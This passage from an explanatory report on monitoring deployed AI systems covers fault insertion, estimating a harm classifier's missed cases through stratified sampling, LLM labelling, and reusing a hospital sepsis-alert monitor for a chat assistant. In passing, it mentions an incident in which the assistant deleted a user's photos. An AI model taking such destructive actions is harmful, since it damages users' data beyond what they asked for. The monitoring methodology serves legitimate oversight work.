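Evaluations for slower changes are harder to schedule. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question. OpenAI found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although updates to instructions may explain part of that variation. The operator could repeat its usage study every month and add tests for any group whose share of traffic has doubled. After small changes to the assistant's instructions, the operator can start with the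 fixed prompts it already runs every night to detect drift, and rerun the larger set if those answers change.

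## Testing an existing monitor on a new system

A team that moves a monitor to another system has to test it there, just as an operator has to rerun its tests after changing its system. If the engineers who monitor the sepsis alert also take over the assistant and want to reuse their software, some parts will work as they are and some will need new settings. Others will run without an error message but give no useful information about the assistant, so the engineers have to test each part separately.

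Many teams have no monitor to reuse. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools include a plan for surveillance after release. Some hospitals probably monitor tools without such a plan, but Dolin and colleagues describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

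### Checking the monitor's assumptions

The engineers can start by listing what must be true for each part of the monitor to work, then check each assumption against the new system's records.

| Assumption | How to check it | Sepsis alert | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs have a fixed form | Count the input fields that every record shares | 40 | Only a few, such as language and type of account |
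| Outcomes arrive | Count the outputs with a confirmed outcome after a week | Nearly all | None |
| Reference data stay valid | Compare two past months in which nothing went wrong | Small seasonal differences | Large shifts in topic when school terms start |
| The team knows the likely failures | Compare recent complaints with the monitor's list of faults | Most are on the list | Many aren't |
| Errors are common enough to count | Divide known errors by total traffic | 5% | About 0.01% |

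A part whose assumption fails may appear to work perfectly. The assistant has no outcomes, so if the hospital's weekly program treats a missing outcome as "no error", it will show an error rate of 0% every week. Even if the assistant had outcomes, the hospital's 7% limit would be useless, because harmful conversations would have to become 700 times as common to exceed it.

These assumptions depend more on the system's task than on the type of model. The bank that sorts email with a language model, for example, could probably reuse most of a monitor built for an ordinary classifier.

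### A silent run and inserted faults

Next, the engineers run the old monitor beside the assistant for two weeks and send its alarms to a log instead of to staff, and an analyst then checks them. Suppose the alarm for slow replies goes off twice, both times because servers were overloaded, and the drift test on reply length goes off on 13 of the 14 nights, but the analyst finds no fault on any of those 13.

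The engineers can also use the silent run to set new thresholds, but they shouldn't test a threshold on the data they used to choose it. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking thresholds on a later period, so the engineers could set them in the first week and test them in the second.

The engineers can learn little from two quiet weeks about how the monitor handles faults that didn't occur, so they also need to insert some. They should do this in a test copy, where no patient or user can be harmed. For the sepsis alert, they might send one ward's lactate readings in the wrong units. For the assistant, they might cut off the end of an uploaded document, make the search return an outdated page, or replay the session in which the assistant deleted the user's photos. Naveed and colleagues also suggest combining faults from several layers of a system and measuring whether the monitor locates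 the original fault. They offer these as directions for future work, not as a proven procedure.

Inserted faults give a first estimate of recall. If staff write 300 harmful conversations and the assistant's classifier flags 270, its recall on those conversations is 90%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. But staff can only write about harms they have thought of, and real users may phrase their requests differently, so the engineers still have to search real traffic for harmful conversations that the classifier missed.

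### Why missed cases are hard to count

The hospital gets this information with little extra work because it doesn't have to search for the errors its detector missed. Suppose the detector flags predictions likely to be wrong. A week later, the hospital can see from the outcomes which predictions were wrong, whether or not the detector flagged them. If the detector flagged 630 of the week's 700 wrong predictions, its recall was 90%, give or take about two points. Early treatment will distort some of the outcomes.

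The assistant's classifier flags 10,089 conversations a day, and reviewers who read them all find that 90 are harmful. These two counts are enough to calculate precision. To calculate recall, the operator also needs to know how many of the other 989,911 conversations were harmful. The true number in this example is ten, but the operator cannot look it up.

If people read 3,000 random unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm among unflagged conversations is about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, the classifier could be missing about 990 harmful conversations a day. It might have caught only 90 of 1,080, so the audit shows only that its recall is above about 8%.

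The audit was also likely to find no misses, however good or bad the classifier was. A sample of 3,000 has a 97% chance of containing no misses if there are ten a day, and still a 76% chance if there are 90, which would mean a recall of only 50%.

A larger audit can support a stronger claim, but the cost rises quickly. The figures in the table apply when each review costs $2 and reviewers find no harm.

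| Recall the audit would demonstrate | Misses a day it allows | Reviews needed | Cost | Chance that a classifier with 90% recall passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8% | 990 | 3,000 | $6,000 | 97% |
| Above 50% | 90 | 33,000 | $66,000 | 72% |
| Above 80% | 22 | 132,000 | $264,000 | 26% |

A monitor can miss most of what it should catch and still score high on accuracy, which operators might report because it is easy to calculate and usually looks good. The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that regulators should interpret this as precision and recall. They built a filter from ten keywords and tested it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95%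 accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

Wei and colleagues wanted to estimate, to within 20% of its true value, the share of toxic comments the filter had left behind. That share was 4.1%, so a random sample of about 2,200 comments would be enough. With ten misses a day, the assistant's operator would need about 9.5 million random conversations for the same relative precision.

### Looking where misses are likely

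The operator can do better by reviewing more of the unflagged conversations that look suspicious. In stratified sampling, it sorts them into bands by score and reviews a random sample from each band. If band h contains N_h conversations, and reviewers find m_h harmful ones among the n_h they read, then:

estimated misses = Σ N_h × m_h / n_h

recall = harmful conversations caught / (harmful conversations caught + estimated misses)

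If reviewers read one in ten conversations from a band, each miss they find there counts as ten. Weighting misses this way keeps the estimate unbiased even when the scores are poor, although poor scores waste reviews.

The scores should come from a different detector than the one being tested, because a classifier may give its worst misses very low scores. This happened with the invoice that went to the wrong accountant. Wei and colleagues sorted the comments with a fine-tuned language model separate from their keyword filter.

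Suppose a second detector scores all the assistant's unflagged conversations, and eight of the ten misses are among the 20,000 highest-scoring ones. The operator can allocate 3,000 reviews in several ways.

| Reviews from the top 20,000 | Reviews from the rest | Standard error of the estimated number of misses |
|---|---|---|
| About 60, by chance | About 2,940, by chance | 57 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 45 |
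| 670 | 2,330 | 33 |

Putting too many of the reviews in the top band makes the estimate unreliable. With only 1,000 reviews outside that band, a single miss found among them would count as about 970 misses and could badly distort the estimate. The operator won't know the best split in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample in each band first and using it to divide the remaining reviews.

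Even a standard error of 33 is too large when the true number is ten. If the operator repeats the audit every day for a month, the standard error of the daily average falls to about six, compared with about ten for random sampling. The operator could then tell a recall of 90% from one of 50%, but the month's 90,000 reviews would cost $180,000.

Reviewing more of the high-scoring conversations also means an operator can conclude less when reviewers find no harm. If they find none in 1,000 conversations from the low-scoring group, up to 0.3% of that group could still be harmful, or about 2,900 conversations a day. The random audit of 3,000 limited the total to about 990. An operator worried mainly about harms that neither detector recognises should therefore keep a sizeable random sample.

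### Tests of better sampling

In their simulation, Wei and colleagues reduced the number of labels by up to half with the best version of stratified sampling, but the worst versions did no better than random sampling.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined stratified sampling with importance sampling. Their method divides cases into groups, such as those from each version of a model, then draws more of the suspicious cases within each group and gives each error it finds a correspondingly smaller weight. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) had already applied importance sampling to rare categories with very few labels.

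The following results show how many times as many random labels an engineer would need for the same accuracy.

| Data | Labels | Groups only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private dataset with 0.44% errors | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| The same dataset | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 50 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Scores alone did slightly worse than random sampling on the breast cancer data, probably because they were a poor guide to the model's errors there. Combining the methods protected against this, but an adaptive method, which updates its choices as labels arrive, did better on images of handwritten digits.

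All the tests used classifiers, and the researchers already had the correct labels. The rarest errors in the tests were 44 times as common as the assistant's harmful conversations. The results are therefore stronger evidence for using the method on the sepsis alert's successors than on the assistant.

Companies also try to reduce the cost of each label. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the daily share of views that go to prohibited content. A machine-learning model helps to choose the sample, and a language model labels it. Meta's *prevalence metric* also counts views, which gives more weight to posts that more people see. Meta uses people to label its sample.

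When harmful conversations are rare, a language model's labelling mistakes can easily outnumber them. A labeller with a 1% false-alarm rate will wrongly mark about 30 of 3,000 harmless conversations as harmful. The assistant's operator would then estimate 9,900 misses a day when there are only ten. People should therefore check every conversation the labeller marks as harmful, and a sample of the others. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a "Golden Set" of expert-labelled examples, which Pinterest uses to compare language models, improve their prompts and check its prevalence figures.

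### Keep, recalibrate or replace

After these tests, the engineers can decide what to do with each part of the hospital's monitor.

| Part of the hospital's monitor | Result on the assistant | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of records with an independent count | Detects deleted records | Keep, with the supplier's bill in place of the ward list |
| Rules for impossible values | Detect malformed tool requests but miss false statements | Keep for exact values |
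| Alarms for slow or failed responses | Detect inserted outages, but the limits suit the hospital's traffic | Recalibrate |
| Drift tests on input fields | Raise false alarms almost every night | Recalibrate, with samples of 2,000 and a minimum size of change |
| Weekly error rate | Shows 0% because no outcomes arrive | Replace with graded samples of conversations |
| Error estimate from the model's risk scores | Has no scores to use | Remove |
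| An email for every alarm | Would produce 10,089 emails a day from the classifier | Replace with a queue ordered by severity |
| Retraining on recent outcomes | Has no outcomes to use | Replace with rollbacks and changes to instructions |

After recalibrating a part, the engineers should insert the faults again, because a looser drift test may stop raising false alarms but also miss a real change. For instance, they could make the test copy refuse 4% of requests instead of 2%. A sample of 2,000 requests would then contain about 80 refusals instead of 40, and the test should still raise an alarm.

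The engineers also have to look for inserted faults that no part of the monitor detected. The hospital's monitor would not detect the deletion of the photos, because it was built for the sepsis alert, which takes no actions. They need to add a check that reads whole sessions and test it in the same way.

### What the literature shows about reusing monitors

Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review covers 94 sources, of which 37 are academic and 57 are grey literature, such as company websites and preprints. The table breaks down the evidence in the 78 that present a monitoring approach or tool. The other 16 report on practitioners' methods and difficulties. An earlier review by Naveed and colleagues covered 136 studies, 100 of them academic, so its counts aren't comparable.

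| Evidence that the monitor works | Academic sources | Grey literature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The evidence is particularly thin for generative AI. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 46 are grey literature and 33 are websites for tools. Only 12 of the 50 also cover another kind of model and so might show whether one monitor can serve both. No source in the review covers all five layers of a system, and the eight broadest cover four.

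These numbers cover only published material that the reviewers could use, and they don't measure how well monitors work. The reviewers excluded methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used, so many laboratory tests of detectors don't appear in the table. They also excluded pages whose terms restricted research or comparisons with competitors. They didn't rate the quality of the sources, and only one person extracted the data from most of them.

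The review also finds that thresholds are common for every family of models, but most other techniques are more common for some families than others.

| Stage | More common in traditional and deep learning | More common in generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Reference data and rules for the form of inputs | – |
| Detect | Statistical tests, distribution comparisons and fixed rules | LLM judges |
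| Analyse | Studies of subgroups and of influential inputs | Inspection of logs and traces, and human review |
| Respond | Automatic retraining | Guardrails that block or change outputs |

Sharing thresholds doesn't save much work, because the difficult part is producing a trustworthy number to compare with them. The hospital gets its number from patients' outcomes, while the assistant's operator gets one from an LLM judge. The comparison also shows only which techniques people use, not why they chose them. Statistical tests may be less common for generative AI because they fail there, or because vendors find LLM judges easier to sell.

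Naveed and colleagues list "monitor transfer", or adapting monitors to different domains such as finance and health care, as an open problem. Adapting a monitor in this way is a smaller step than moving it from a risk score to a chatbot. Thirteen sources report that monitors need customising for each setting, and six offer some help with it.

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes a different kind of reuse for health care, with monitors organised by capability. It argues that traditional monitoring assumes each model has a separate task and gets worse because the data change, and that neither assumption suits general-purpose models. A hospital might, for example, use one monitor for summaries of both referral letters and discharge notes. This could save a lot of work, but a monitor that detects when a summary of a letter omits a diagnosis may not detect when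 a summary of a note omits an allergy, so the hospital would still have to label a sample from each task.

Reports from organisations that monitor their own systems are useful, but they rarely show whether a monitor would work on a different system. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes the monitoring of an agent inside an electronic health record system. It combines controlled experiments, checks of the grading rubric, clinicians' feedback, technical measurements and cost tracking, and concludes that quality monitoring can't wait for later audits or users' complaints. The paper also criticises earlier research on AI scribes, which write notes from consultations. One trial with 20 providers and 8,527 consultations measured the time spent on notes and clinicians' burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate. The paper gives other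 hospitals methods to try, but a study of one generative agent can't show which of them would also work on a sepsis alert.

### One platform for both systems

Several companies sell a single platform for both kinds of system. Naveed and colleagues list 60 tools, and those that cover both traditional and generative models include Arize AI, Azure Machine Learning, Evidently, New Relic, Radicalbit and Superwise. Arize AI, New Relic and Superwise are also among the five tools with the broadest coverage, at four layers each. The reviewers relied on published descriptions and didn't test the tools. Superwise, for example, reports monitoring more than 10 billion model outputs, but that figure doesn't show how many faults the tool found.

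A platform can bring both systems' records into one dashboard, where staff look at charts and receive alarms, without sharing any detectors between the systems. A detector is shared only if the same test finds faults in both systems, perhaps with a different threshold for each.

A shared dashboard helps the engineers because they can use one set of names for versions and errors, one on-call rota and one history of incidents. If a network fault slows both systems, they can see that the problems began at the same minute. Organisational problems and gaps in skills appear in 30 of the review's sources, so a common place to work may help more than another detector. But the engineers should keep access to patients' records separate from access to users' conversations. Ten sources mention problems with privacy and control of data, and sending records to an outside platform can break an organisation's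 rules.

The dashboard can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose it shows that both systems are 95% correct. The sepsis alert's figure comes from 14,000 outcomes a week and has a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The assistant's figure comes from an LLM judge that scored 1,000 conversations, and the judge's mistakes could easily shift it by several points. Staff will probably trust both figures equally, so the dashboard should show where each came from and how uncertain it is.

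Before buying a platform, the engineers can test the claim that it works for both systems by inserting 20 faults into a test copy of each system and recording which detector finds each fault. If only the detectors for outages and missing records work on both, the vendor is selling a shared dashboard with two sets of detectors. That may still be worth the price, but the engineers will have to configure, test and maintain both sets.
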